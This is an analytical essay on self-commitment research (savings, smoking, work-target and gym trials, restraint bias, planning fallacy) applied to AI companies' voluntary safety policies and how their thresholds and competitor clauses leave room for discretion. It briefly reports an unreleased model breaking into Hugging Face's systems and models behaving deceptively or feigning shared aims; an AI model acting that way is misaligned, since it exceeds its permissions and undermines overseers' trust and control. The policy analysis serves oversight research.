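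Commitments worked better for typists in India. For *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan spent about a year with a data-entry company that paid its staff by output. On some days, workers could set themselves a target. Those who reached it earned the usual rate, and those who missed it earned half. Choosing a target could only lower their pay, yet workers chose one roughly a third of the time, and having the choice raised output by about 2% on average.

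Workers also typed about 8% more as payday approached, which suggests that distant rewards motivated them less. Those whose output rose most before payday also gained most from the contracts, and this link grew stronger with experience. They seem to have learned on the job how weakly distant rewards motivated them, and to have used the targets accordingly.

Bai, Handel and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, offered patients with high blood pressure in rural India several kinds of contract under which they would lose money if they did not go to the doctor. A substantial number paid for one, but the offers increased neither visits nor health, and many of those who signed lost their money. Bai and colleagues fitted a model of present bias to the results and concluded that many patients were partially naive, meaning they knew they needed a commitment but were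 too optimistic about whether this one would be enough.

The two settings differ in ways that would matter to an overconfident person. A typist learns by evening whether her target worked and can set another the next day. A patient makes only a few visits a year and feels no better for having gone, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. The typist's commitment also concerns work she is already there to do. These differences could plausibly explain the contrast, but the trials were not designed to test this explanation.

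### Who asks for commitment

In a standard model, a person without self-control problems has no reason to pay to restrict her own choices. Economists have therefore often interpreted demand for commitment as a sign that people know they have such problems. On this interpretation, the participants who set themselves deadlines in the proofreading study were unusually self-aware, and nine in ten is a surprisingly large share.

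Some of them may have had reasons unrelated to temptation. Giné and colleagues point out that an account with restricted withdrawals can also protect money from a spouse, or give a client an excuse when relatives ask for a loan. A smoking contract has fewer such uses, which may be partly why only one smoker in nine signed.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether people accept commitments they have no good reason to accept. They offered gym members some contracts that paid out only if the member went at least a certain number of times, and others that paid out only if the member went less often than that. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though no self-control problem would call for both. Some people presumably misjudged what the contract was worth to them, and others may have felt that they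 ought to accept a researcher's offer.

Whether people accepted a contract was also only weakly related to how present-biased they were or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, fewer wanted a contract. If demand for commitment came mainly from self-knowledge, this information should have raised it. One possible explanation is that people who understand their weakness doubt that the contract on offer will hold them, which is also how John explains the cautious clients in her trial.

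Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found a similar pattern among people who had groceries delivered to their homes. Participants chose their food in advance and could change the order when it arrived. When they were allowed to commit to their advance choice, about half did. But people who tended to change their orders, and so had more need of a commitment, were less likely to commit than those who kept their original orders.

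Other results point the opposite way. In the trial by Ashraf and colleagues, women whose answers suggested present bias were more likely to open the restricted account, and the typists with the largest payday swings made the best use of their targets. The evidence from the smokers is mixed. Those who already avoided places that made them want to smoke were somewhat more likely to sign, which suggests self-knowledge. But a smoker's belief that he would quit within six months predicted signing much more strongly. Smokers who believed this may have been right, or they may have seen the deposit as money they were sure to get back.

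Given these findings, whether people accept a commitment is a poor measure of their self-knowledge. An overconfident person may refuse one because she thinks she doesn't need it, as restraint bias predicts for people who see no danger. She may also accept one because she is sure she will keep it, as John's model predicts for people who realise that they can't save unaided. Only the terms people accept, and what happens afterwards, can show whether they judged themselves accurately.

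### Whether the chosen terms were too weak

Many people accepted commitments that did not hold them. In the smoking trial and in John's instalment account, more than half of the clients lost money on terms they had agreed to a few months earlier, and the blood-pressure patients did no better. These failures are hard to reconcile with accurate forecasts, because a client who expected to default should have declined. The smokers' failures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the savers', because, as Giné and colleagues note, a well-informed person might risk a small deposit for a one-in-three chance of quitting for good.

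It is harder to show that people failed because their penalties were too small. Like the men who set their own fees in Nordgren's abstinence study, most people chose penalties near the bottom of the range. But none of the three Philippine trials assigned larger penalties at random. John's clients might have defaulted as readily with a 500-peso penalty as with a 150-peso one if they had lost interest in the plan or had no spare cash. An experiment could settle this by letting everyone choose a penalty, raising it for a random half, and comparing how many in each group keep their promise. Until someone runs it, weak penalties remain the most likely but unproven explanation for some of the failures.

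A different weakness is better documented: some commitments left the part of the plan that people found difficult voluntary. The savings accounts that restricted withdrawals failed most often because they did not require deposits, and the smoking contract required only one deposit. John's fixed instalments covered more of the difficult part, and offering them raised savings almost three times as much as offering restricted withdrawals did. She assigned the offers at random, so the difference is not due to who received them.

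### What failed commitments cost

The losses were large enough to matter to poor households but not to ruin them. John's defaulting clients paid 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and the smokers who failed lost 277 pesos on average, roughly a tenth of a month's income. Some of the smokers reported that they had at least spent less on cigarettes during the contract.

Averages still make these products look better than they were for the typical client. John's offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, but this was the clients' own money, moved from spending to the bank, while any penalty they paid was a loss. The people who finished their plans probably gained a good deal, since the alternative was often a loan at a moneylender's rates. The 55% who defaulted paid the penalty and got little in return.

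The cost was less visible for clients of the account that restricted withdrawals. If they had chosen to save up to a fixed sum and then stopped, their opening balance stayed locked until they reached the goal or the bank's dormant-account fees used it up.

Failure might also discourage people, but the evidence is mildly reassuring. Of the 54 smokers who failed at six months, seven (13%) passed the surprise test at twelve, about the same rate as in the control group. The signers probably wanted to quit more than the average smoker did, so the comparison makes the contract look slightly better than it was, but it shows no sign that losing the deposit discouraged them from trying to quit.

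The blood-pressure contracts had the worst results, because people paid and nobody's health improved. Carrera and colleagues also estimated that their gym contracts, which increased exercise, left members worse off overall than they would have been without the offer. Both conclusions rely on models of what people really want, and a reader who gives more weight to the later self would judge them differently. Losing money without changing behaviour is the clearest harm, since a person would regret it from the point of view of either the earlier or the later self.

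### Whether other people's terms do better

The best-known argument for letting someone else set the terms came from the retracted paper, and the remaining evidence is mixed. In the replication, participants with imposed weekly deadlines submitted 52% of the texts, more than either other group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hyndman and Bisin also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham in which students did worse under imposed terms. Students earned 95 dollars if they spent 75 hours studying over five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they had only this final target, compared with about 40% when the researchers also required about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

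That requirement was meant to help procrastinators, but it also caused problems for anyone who had one bad week. A deadline prevents people from doing the work later, when it may be easier, and an outsider who doesn't know their schedules can easily set it for the wrong time. Bisin and Hyndman's earlier experiment, which allowed no late submissions, suggests another difficulty, because participants put off the work until shortly before the deadline, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time.

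Outsiders who helped usually set some of the terms and left the rest to the person. The Indian company fixed the penalty at half the normal rate, and the typists chose their targets. John's bank fixed the rule for default and a minimum penalty, and the clients chose what to save for and by when. Each side decided what it was better placed to judge, since the typist knew how much she could type in a day and the company had no reason to be optimistic about her willpower.

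Carrera and colleagues calculated that a fixed subsidy for each gym visit would produce the same increase in exercise more efficiently than their commitment contracts. A subsidy does not require people to predict their own behaviour, but someone else has to pay for it and want the same result as the recipient.

In the field trials with penalties, outsiders also enforced the commitments. A bank held the deposits and arranged the urine test, and an employer counted the output. Participants never had to decide, on the day, whether they had broken their own rule and owed the money. The trials therefore show how often people break commitments when someone else checks, but not how they would have done if they had judged their own compliance.

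## The argument from these findings to AI safety policies

In the field trials, a bank or an employer decided whether people had kept their commitments. AI companies mostly decide this for themselves, and they can also rewrite the commitment, so fewer outsiders can catch an overconfident promise. But nobody appears to have tested whether restraint bias weakens AI safety policies, or to have argued in detail that it does, so the connection is an inference from studies of people outside AI companies who faced different pressures.

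Nordgren came closest to this argument in 2009, when he warned that any system relying on people to control themselves will fall prey to restraint bias, and then commented on oversight of business and political leaders. The Kellogg School of Management's press release also lists greed among the impulses the research concerned, but none of the four experiments tested it.

Writers on AI policy have made related arguments. *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a LessWrong forum post, uses the story of Odysseus tied to the mast to argue for choosing limits on AI in advance. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, recommends rules that limit the damage if the people following them are wrong, for example in believing that they must build a dangerous technology before others do. He is concerned with overconfidence about the situation, whereas restraint bias is overconfidence about one's own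 self-control. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* proposes replacing AI companies' approach with the risk management that other industries use.

The nearest match to this argument is a worry that Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, attributes to many of his critics. They fear that AI companies will do the wrong thing when it matters, and that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, in which people talk themselves into the conclusion they want. Karnofsky calls this fair as far as it goes. He led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president, so he has inside knowledge and a strong interest in the outcome.

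To get from the experiments to the policies, one has to accept five claims:

1. People in calm conditions overestimate how well they will restrain themselves later.
2. The people who write a safety policy stand to a later release decision as a calm person stands to a temptation.
3. Working as an organisation does not correct the error.
4. The error leads them to write weak rules.
5. The later pressure distorts their judgment and does not merely bring new information.

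The experiments and field data support the first claim for many people and several kinds of temptation. But they describe averages, and the people who devised these policies don't sound naive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which stated that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, wrote in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that nobody should expect voluntary promises, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

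In the models' terms, both put β̂, the believed strength of later restraint, well below 1, though it may still have been too high. They were also writing about AI companies in general, and the managers of any one company may have had a higher opinion of themselves, much as the Cornell students expected to buy more daffodils than their classmates would.

### Commercial rivalry is not a craving

Loewenstein's explanation of the cold-to-hot gap does not transfer easily to a company, because it depends on people being unable to call up a bodily feeling once it has passed. A manager deciding whether to release a finished model may be tired or afraid, but her main reason for releasing it is that a competitor is about to release one too, and she can easily remember the last time that happened.

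Rivalry doesn't come and go as hunger does. Anthropic already had competitors when it published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, so the people who wrote it weren't calm in the way that someone who has just eaten is. But they didn't yet have a finished model that their own rule required them to hold back.

The better comparison for a developer writing a safety policy is with people who promise to do work later. Augenblick and Rabin's participants expected to do more dull typing than they chose to do on the day, and no craving was involved. In the charity studies, students overestimated their own generosity. Their position resembles a developer's, because a student who buys a daffodil pays for it and other people benefit, just as a developer that delays a release bears most of the loss and most of the people it protects are outside the company.

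This evidence shows that people can misjudge their later conduct even when no bodily need is involved. But it comes from decisions about a few dollars or an hour's work, and delaying a model may cost a company a great deal of money. Large stakes could make the error smaller, since companies employ people to forecast costs, while a student guessing about flowers has no reason to be careful. They could also make it larger, because the temptation grows too. The studies don't show which effect is stronger.

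A different kind of optimism may matter more. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross had people predict how long academic and everyday tasks would take them. People underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. They imagined their plans going as intended instead of consulting their past experience, and they explained past delays in ways that made them seem irrelevant.

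An if-then commitment contains this kind of forecast, because the developer promises to have a safeguard ready by the time a capability arrives. If the safeguard is late, managers must hold the model back or break the promise, even if they judged their own willpower correctly. Among the ways optimism could undermine a safety policy, this one has the best support from research on work rather than appetites. But it is a different error from restraint bias, and stricter penalties would not help engineers finish the safeguard sooner.

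### What groups do to a forecast

Companies write policies in committees, and group discussion can increase optimism rather than correct it. In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that discussion made groups' forecasts of the time they would need for joint tasks more optimistic.

*The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), a thesis on the same question, describes two studies. In one, participants who had information about previous completion times completed a puzzle together and could earn money by finishing quickly. In the other, they had an incentive to complete a take-home assignment as a group. Half the participants wrote down a private prediction before any discussion. In both studies, people tended to underestimate how long they would take, and discussion made their predictions more optimistic. Information about earlier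 times was evidently not enough to prevent this.

A digest by the British Psychological Society gives two reasons. According to notes the participants made afterwards, people in groups focused on encouraging facts, such as their own skill and their team-mates' apparent ability. They may also have wanted to seem positive to one another. Both could easily happen in a company. Someone at a drafting meeting may hesitate to predict that her colleagues will give way as soon as a competitor launches a product, because it would sound like an accusation.

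These groups, though, were forecasting how quickly they would finish a puzzle or an assignment, not how much restraint they would show while running a business. Discussion can also help. Minson, Mueller and Larrick found in 2017 that on hard estimation questions, talking helps people identify a plausible range and discard far-fetched answers that would distort the group's average. Whether discussion improves a forecast may depend on whether the members want a particular answer to be true, as people usually do when predicting their own success but not when estimating an unfamiliar quantity.

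Organisations can avoid some of the damage by asking people separately. Buehler and his colleagues suggest collecting individual forecasts and combining them without discussion. Medvec, Berger and colleagues, in *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?*, give executives similar advice for meetings held under time pressure, because asking people privately brings out facts that only one person knows and facts that count against the favoured plan. They add that an executive may not want such facts, and may be using the meeting to push a decision through.

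An organisation can also bring in people who do not share the temptation. Karnofsky (2024) noted that two companies' policies involved the board of directors or the wider staff in important decisions and mentioned outside audits. The more people see a decision, the more likely somebody is to notice a breach, but directors may lack the power or information to act on it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley drew on their time on OpenAI's board to argue that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves.

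Outside auditors are better placed to correct the bias, since people in both the planning and the charity studies predicted others' behaviour more accurately than their own. But auditors can only do this if the company shows them the evidence and can't dismiss them for an unwelcome answer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic still set its own safety goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. Outsiders reviewed its risk reports only under narrow conditions. Anthropic said this was because no well-established organisations existed to do more.

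Staff turnover could help or harm, because a newcomer has no pride invested in an old rule and may see its faults sooner, but also made no promise and may drop it more easily. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later argued against. He had, however, helped to design the general idea. Still, a newcomer who argues against an organization's commitment does not have to admit to having made it, as someone who breaks a personal resolution does.

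Karnofsky also gives the best evidence that a company can hold itself to a rule. He believes Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger defences than it otherwise would have against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal gave them a reason to cooperate. After the company published a report on those defences, people who wanted to loosen them had to consider how to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's account of his own employer, but the mechanism is plausible and takes little effort to set up.

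So the third claim does not hold in general. It is most credible where the same few people write the rule, decide whether it applies and profit from the release.

### One error, two faults

Overconfidence can undermine a policy by making its promises too ambitious or its safeguards against breaking them too weak. The smoker example from the earlier models shows how one misjudgment produces both problems.

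Suppose a developer promises to hold back a model until a safeguard is ready. Breaking the promise would cause the company a loss of 100 later, from damaged trust and harm the model does. When the managers decide whether to keep the promise, they will count later losses at half their value (β = 0.5), but while writing the policy they expect to count them at three quarters (β̂ = 0.75). They will therefore keep the promise only if the loss from holding back is at most 50, though they expect to keep it for any loss up to 75.

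If holding back turns out to cost 60, they will have seen no need to add a penalty to their promise, and they will break it because they lack the resolve to keep it. If they know from the start that holding back will cost 90, they can foresee that they would give way, so they add a penalty. They need a penalty of 80, since half of 180 is 90, but they choose 20, a quarter of that, since three quarters of 120 is 90.

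The two faults should differ in what the policy says and in how it fails. Where the promises are too ambitious, the text will commit the company to demanding safeguards without estimating how long they will take or what a delay would cost, and it will include few means of enforcement. As the capability approaches, the staff will be somewhat surprised to find that they can't or won't deliver, and the company will either miss the promise or scale it back. Where the locks are too weak, the policy's writers did expect trouble, so the text will include obstacles to backsliding, such as a board vote or a duty to notify somebody, but ones that a determined management can clear. The company will keep its word while the sacrifice is small. When it grows large, the managers will go through the required steps and release the model anyway.

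Overconfident people can also write rules that leave room for discretion. The woman with the weeknight drinking rule left the decision to the evening because she expected few lapses. A manager who trusts her future judgment has no strong reason either to write an exception clause for herself or to leave one out. A loosely worded policy is therefore weak evidence about how well the people who wrote it know themselves.

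Karnofsky's account suggests that excessive ambition was a bigger problem for the first generation of policies than weak barriers to loosening them. He writes that he always expected the first policy to be revised, and that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had believed, as many people do, that loosening it later would be dishonourable. He had assumed that companies would refuse to promise what they couldn't achieve, and that some safeguards that seemed out of reach might prove possible. By 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris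 Painter of METR says that some of the safeguards these commitments require might not be technically possible yet.

These are misjudgments about engineering and politics. Nobody in these accounts says that the company expected to resist a temptation and then could not. The misjudgments meant that keeping the promise required far greater sacrifices than its authors had expected, which is enough to make a company break a promise even if its authors knew exactly how strong their own resolve was.

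Karnofsky proposes setting goals that are ambitious but achievable, and relying on embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to enforce them. In the example, this means choosing a promise that costs less than 50, which the company will keep without a further penalty. A critic who cares more about the costlier safeguard would retain the costlier promise and raise the penalty to 80. The psychological findings can't settle which approach is better, because that depends on how much safety the costlier promise would add.

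### Why a broken promise does not prove bias

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) covered a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Restraint bias would predict such a retreat, but so would several explanations that involve no misjudgment.

One explanation is that the companies learned something. The 2023 proposal assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that a warning based on them might move governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal overestimated the tests. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence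 that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation, in which a company can show neither low nor high risk, a grey zone, and doubts that a company that paused in it would persuade anyone. Someone under no temptation could have learned the same thing about the tests.

Some of the pressures that changed the policy were not new, however. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update", and METR had warned in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A company that foresaw a pressure can't later cite it as new information, though it may have learned how strong the pressure was.

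Managers may also judge themselves accurately and still do the risky thing because it serves their interests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how developers who value safety may still release early if they expect to fall behind, so that individually reasonable choices can lead to a less safe result. It cautions that competition does not always reduce safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a harsher view, that market forces will probably push firms to release models even when they understand internally that serious harm is likely. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), one company's weaker standards also give the others a market incentive to weaken theirs.

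Showing distortion requires finding a judgment that should have depended only on the facts but changed with the consequences of the answer. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is such a judgment, and Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence available on it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive.

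Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He may be right, but insiders are poorly placed to know. Nordgren found that people looking back from a calm state tend to overlook the drive that was acting on them. An evaluator with no stake in the release could judge the same test results, and a consistent difference between the evaluator's judgments and the company's would be good evidence of distortion.

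His account also points to a problem with strict rules. A company has more reason to deny crossing a threshold when it would lose more by admitting it. If the company's own staff decide whether the threshold has been crossed, a heavy penalty may make their reports less honest instead of making their conduct safer. A strict rule therefore needs an independent judge of whether it applies, much as the escape clauses that Halac and Yared studied depend on an audit.

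Some people would defer to the earlier judgment. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a rule that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a pause once AI systems behave deceptively or pretend to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly so, and that companies should pause as if they had committed to the rule. This is a useful check on gradual drift in standards. But the paper's author chose the rule knowing what has happened since, and someone in 2020 might have written it because she did not know how such behaviour would look in practice.

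### Other reasons for a loose policy

Companies may also have left their policies loose on purpose. METR's 2023 proposal advised developers to include a clause letting them continue, in certain circumstances, if rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous. Developers using the clause were to tell their staff, their board and the authorities openly that they were doing so and that their own work was no longer safe. *AI companies' commitments* likewise recommends conditional promises where acting alone would be costly and ineffective. People who write such clauses have thought about the pressure, but they can still be overconfident about how they will use the clauses, like the woman who gave herself an emergency allowance and then claimed it every month.

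Uncertainty is an equally good reason. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that the first policies were less than a year old and that many of the tests then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He noted that some companies allow for this with a buffer, which triggers the safeguard when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. A buffer protects much better against tests that miss something than against managers who would rather not act on the result.

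Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry practices that began as voluntary promises can become the basis of negligence lawsuits. He counts this in favour of voluntary promises because it pushes companies towards safety. But the risk of lawsuits also gives a company's lawyers a motive to soften the wording of a promise before the company publishes it.

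Finally, a company may gain from seeming more tightly bound than it is. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argues that Anthropic presented its first policy misleadingly, because the text did not strictly require a pause. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, and objects that a promise someone can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. If the critic's report is accurate, the employees may have been promoting the policy or may have sincerely believed that it would hold, and only sincere belief would resemble restraint bias.

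The table lists what each reason implies about a policy's wording and about what the company will do when the policy becomes expensive to keep. These predictions are inferences from the reasons, and more than one reason may apply to the same policy.

| Reason for a loose policy | Expected wording | Expected conduct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flexibility | Exceptions with stated conditions and a duty to announce their use | The company says openly that it is using an exception |
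| Real uncertainty | Precise rules for the next level of capability, vaguer ones beyond it | Revisions follow new findings, and some make the rules stricter |
| Legal caution | Soft verbs throughout, even where a promise would cost little | The company often does more than the wording requires |
| Public relations | Wording weaker than the company's public statements | The company keeps to the wording and disappoints people who relied on the statements |

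A policy with weak locks could look like any of these on paper, but it differs in that its writers believed it would hold. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests a way to tell such motives apart in individuals. People who know they face temptation will pay to bind themselves, those who know they face uncertainty will pay to keep their options open, and those who recognise neither will pay for neither. The test works less well on companies, because policy writers give up almost nothing by leaving a policy loose, so their choice reveals little about what they expected.

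A company could run a better test on itself by privately asking each drafter, while they are writing the rule, how likely the company would be to delay a finished model by three months if the rule required it, and keeping the answers. If most of them said it was unlikely, they knew the rule was weak when they wrote it. If they were confident and the company then released the model without the required delay, they probably overestimated its restraint, unless something had happened that none of them could have foreseen.

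## What AI safety policies bind and what they leave open

Outsiders can read a safety policy and judge how much it leaves to the discretion of a manager who wants to release a model, though they can't see what its drafters privately expected. The three most relevant policies here are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has been at version 2 since April 2025; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google issued on 17 April.

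OpenAI may soon replace its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new safety reviews but presents no new framework.

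The table lists answers to five questions about each policy. It marks the Google DeepMind answers that come from the 2025 versions of its policy.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the threshold? | Partly: "double the rate of progress" in AI | Partly: a fivefold speed-up for AI research, verbal descriptions elsewhere | Hardly: levels depend on estimates of severe harm (2025) |
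| Who decides that a model has met it? | The chief executive and one officer make "the ultimate determination" | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Google's own review bodies |
| What if a competitor goes ahead? | Promises to delay only if it leads, or if every close rival is careful | May lower its safeguards, on four conditions | Its adoption of the measures may depend on other developers (2025) |
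| How can the company change the policy? | The board approves; new text can apply on the day it appears | Company leaders approve, on the same group's advice | It issues new versions, four in under two years |
| What follows from a breach? | Internal investigation, yearly outside check of procedure | Staff can report concerns internally | It would "aim to share information" with governments about unmitigated risks (2025) |

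None of the three policies gives anyone outside the company the power to impose a penalty or stop a release.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

A threshold limits discretion only if two people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether a model has crossed it. Most of these thresholds describe an ability in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into attacks, largely by itself. Engineers can test some of this by giving the model systems to attack, but they still have to decide how many systems count as many and which ones are well protected. OpenAI nevertheless put Astra at this level in September, the first of its models to be placed there, so a developer doesn't always interpret vague words in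 its own favour.

Google DeepMind's thresholds are harder to test. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reached the cybersecurity level if it helped attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and how well their victims defend themselves, and testing the model alone can't measure either.

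OpenAI comes closest to a measurement in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can meet it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Because the baseline is fixed at 2024, the company can't revise it upwards as its work speeds up.

Anthropic also measures the pace of research, and its clause is worth reading in full because the company has had to apply it. The clause concerns AI that automates AI research, and a developer's models can meet it in either of two ways. They might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which three things must hold:

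- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

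Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in capability inputs. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in a single year.

The result depends heavily on what the company treats as normal. Suppose efficiency had once quadrupled in a year without help from AI, making the normal gain twelvefold. A year with an 81-fold gain would then count as only 1.77 times the normal rate, and the model would miss a threshold it exactly met under the lower baseline. Other phrases leave similar room for interpretation.

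| Decisive words | How a strict manager could read them | How a manager eager to continue could read them |
|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | A credible forecast is enough | Wait until finished models show the doubling |
| "fastest rate of extended progress" without AI's help | Leave out recent years, when AI was already helping | Count a recent fast year as unaided, which raises the bar |
| "plausible" | Nobody has to prove that automation was the cause | Name a rival cause, such as new chips or staff |
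| "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Assume so unless something is clearly in the way | Point to a bottleneck that might slow things down |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards saying that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

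The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR estimated in another report that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the same evidence and clause that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Putting a number in the rule therefore narrowed the disagreement but did not end it.

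On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. This was the strict reading of "observe or expect". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

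This is some evidence against the suspicion that companies will always read such clauses loosely. But Anthropic also had less to lose by admitting it than it would have had under its earlier policy, when crossing a high threshold could have forced it to pause. What it now plans to do at this threshold includes:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats;
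- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and tendencies;
- finding ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

Alongside these plans, Anthropic lists much more demanding measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand most hackers working for leading states and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

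As Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic mostly judges its own progress on such plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October, almost three months early, it met its goal of using an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic had set the goal, built the system and compared the system's results with those of outsiders. The goal required the system to match or exceed what outsiders could find on chemical and biological weapons, whereas the policy requires Anthropic's testing to perform better than theirs. The difference is small, but a company that judges itself can choose which wording to use.

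### When a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic sets out its promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. The most important one applies when the company has developed or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model (one that crosses the threshold for automated research) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

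If competitors' published models were well behind and nothing suggested a breakthrough, a strict manager would call that clear evidence, and the promise would apply. She would define a significant lead in advance, perhaps as three months, and ask someone with no stake in the release to estimate the actual lead.

A manager who wanted to continue could point out that companies keep their best models secret for months. Because of that secrecy, she couldn't show clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the promise to wait would never take effect. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether these conditions hold and will have to use its best judgment. The clause requires evidence for waiting rather than for continuing, so uncertainty favours going ahead.

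Delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and needs a year to make a new model safe. If its closest rival keeps working, Anthropic's lead shrinks by a month for each month of delay. If managers consider anything under three months insignificant, the promise to delay lapses after five months, with seven months of safety work still to do.

Anthropic makes one other promise to delay. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions before continuing. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless, so the policy contains no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

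The policy does include a check for that case. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's Risk Reports. But if the argument for going ahead depends largely on other developers' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this does not commit it to pausing.

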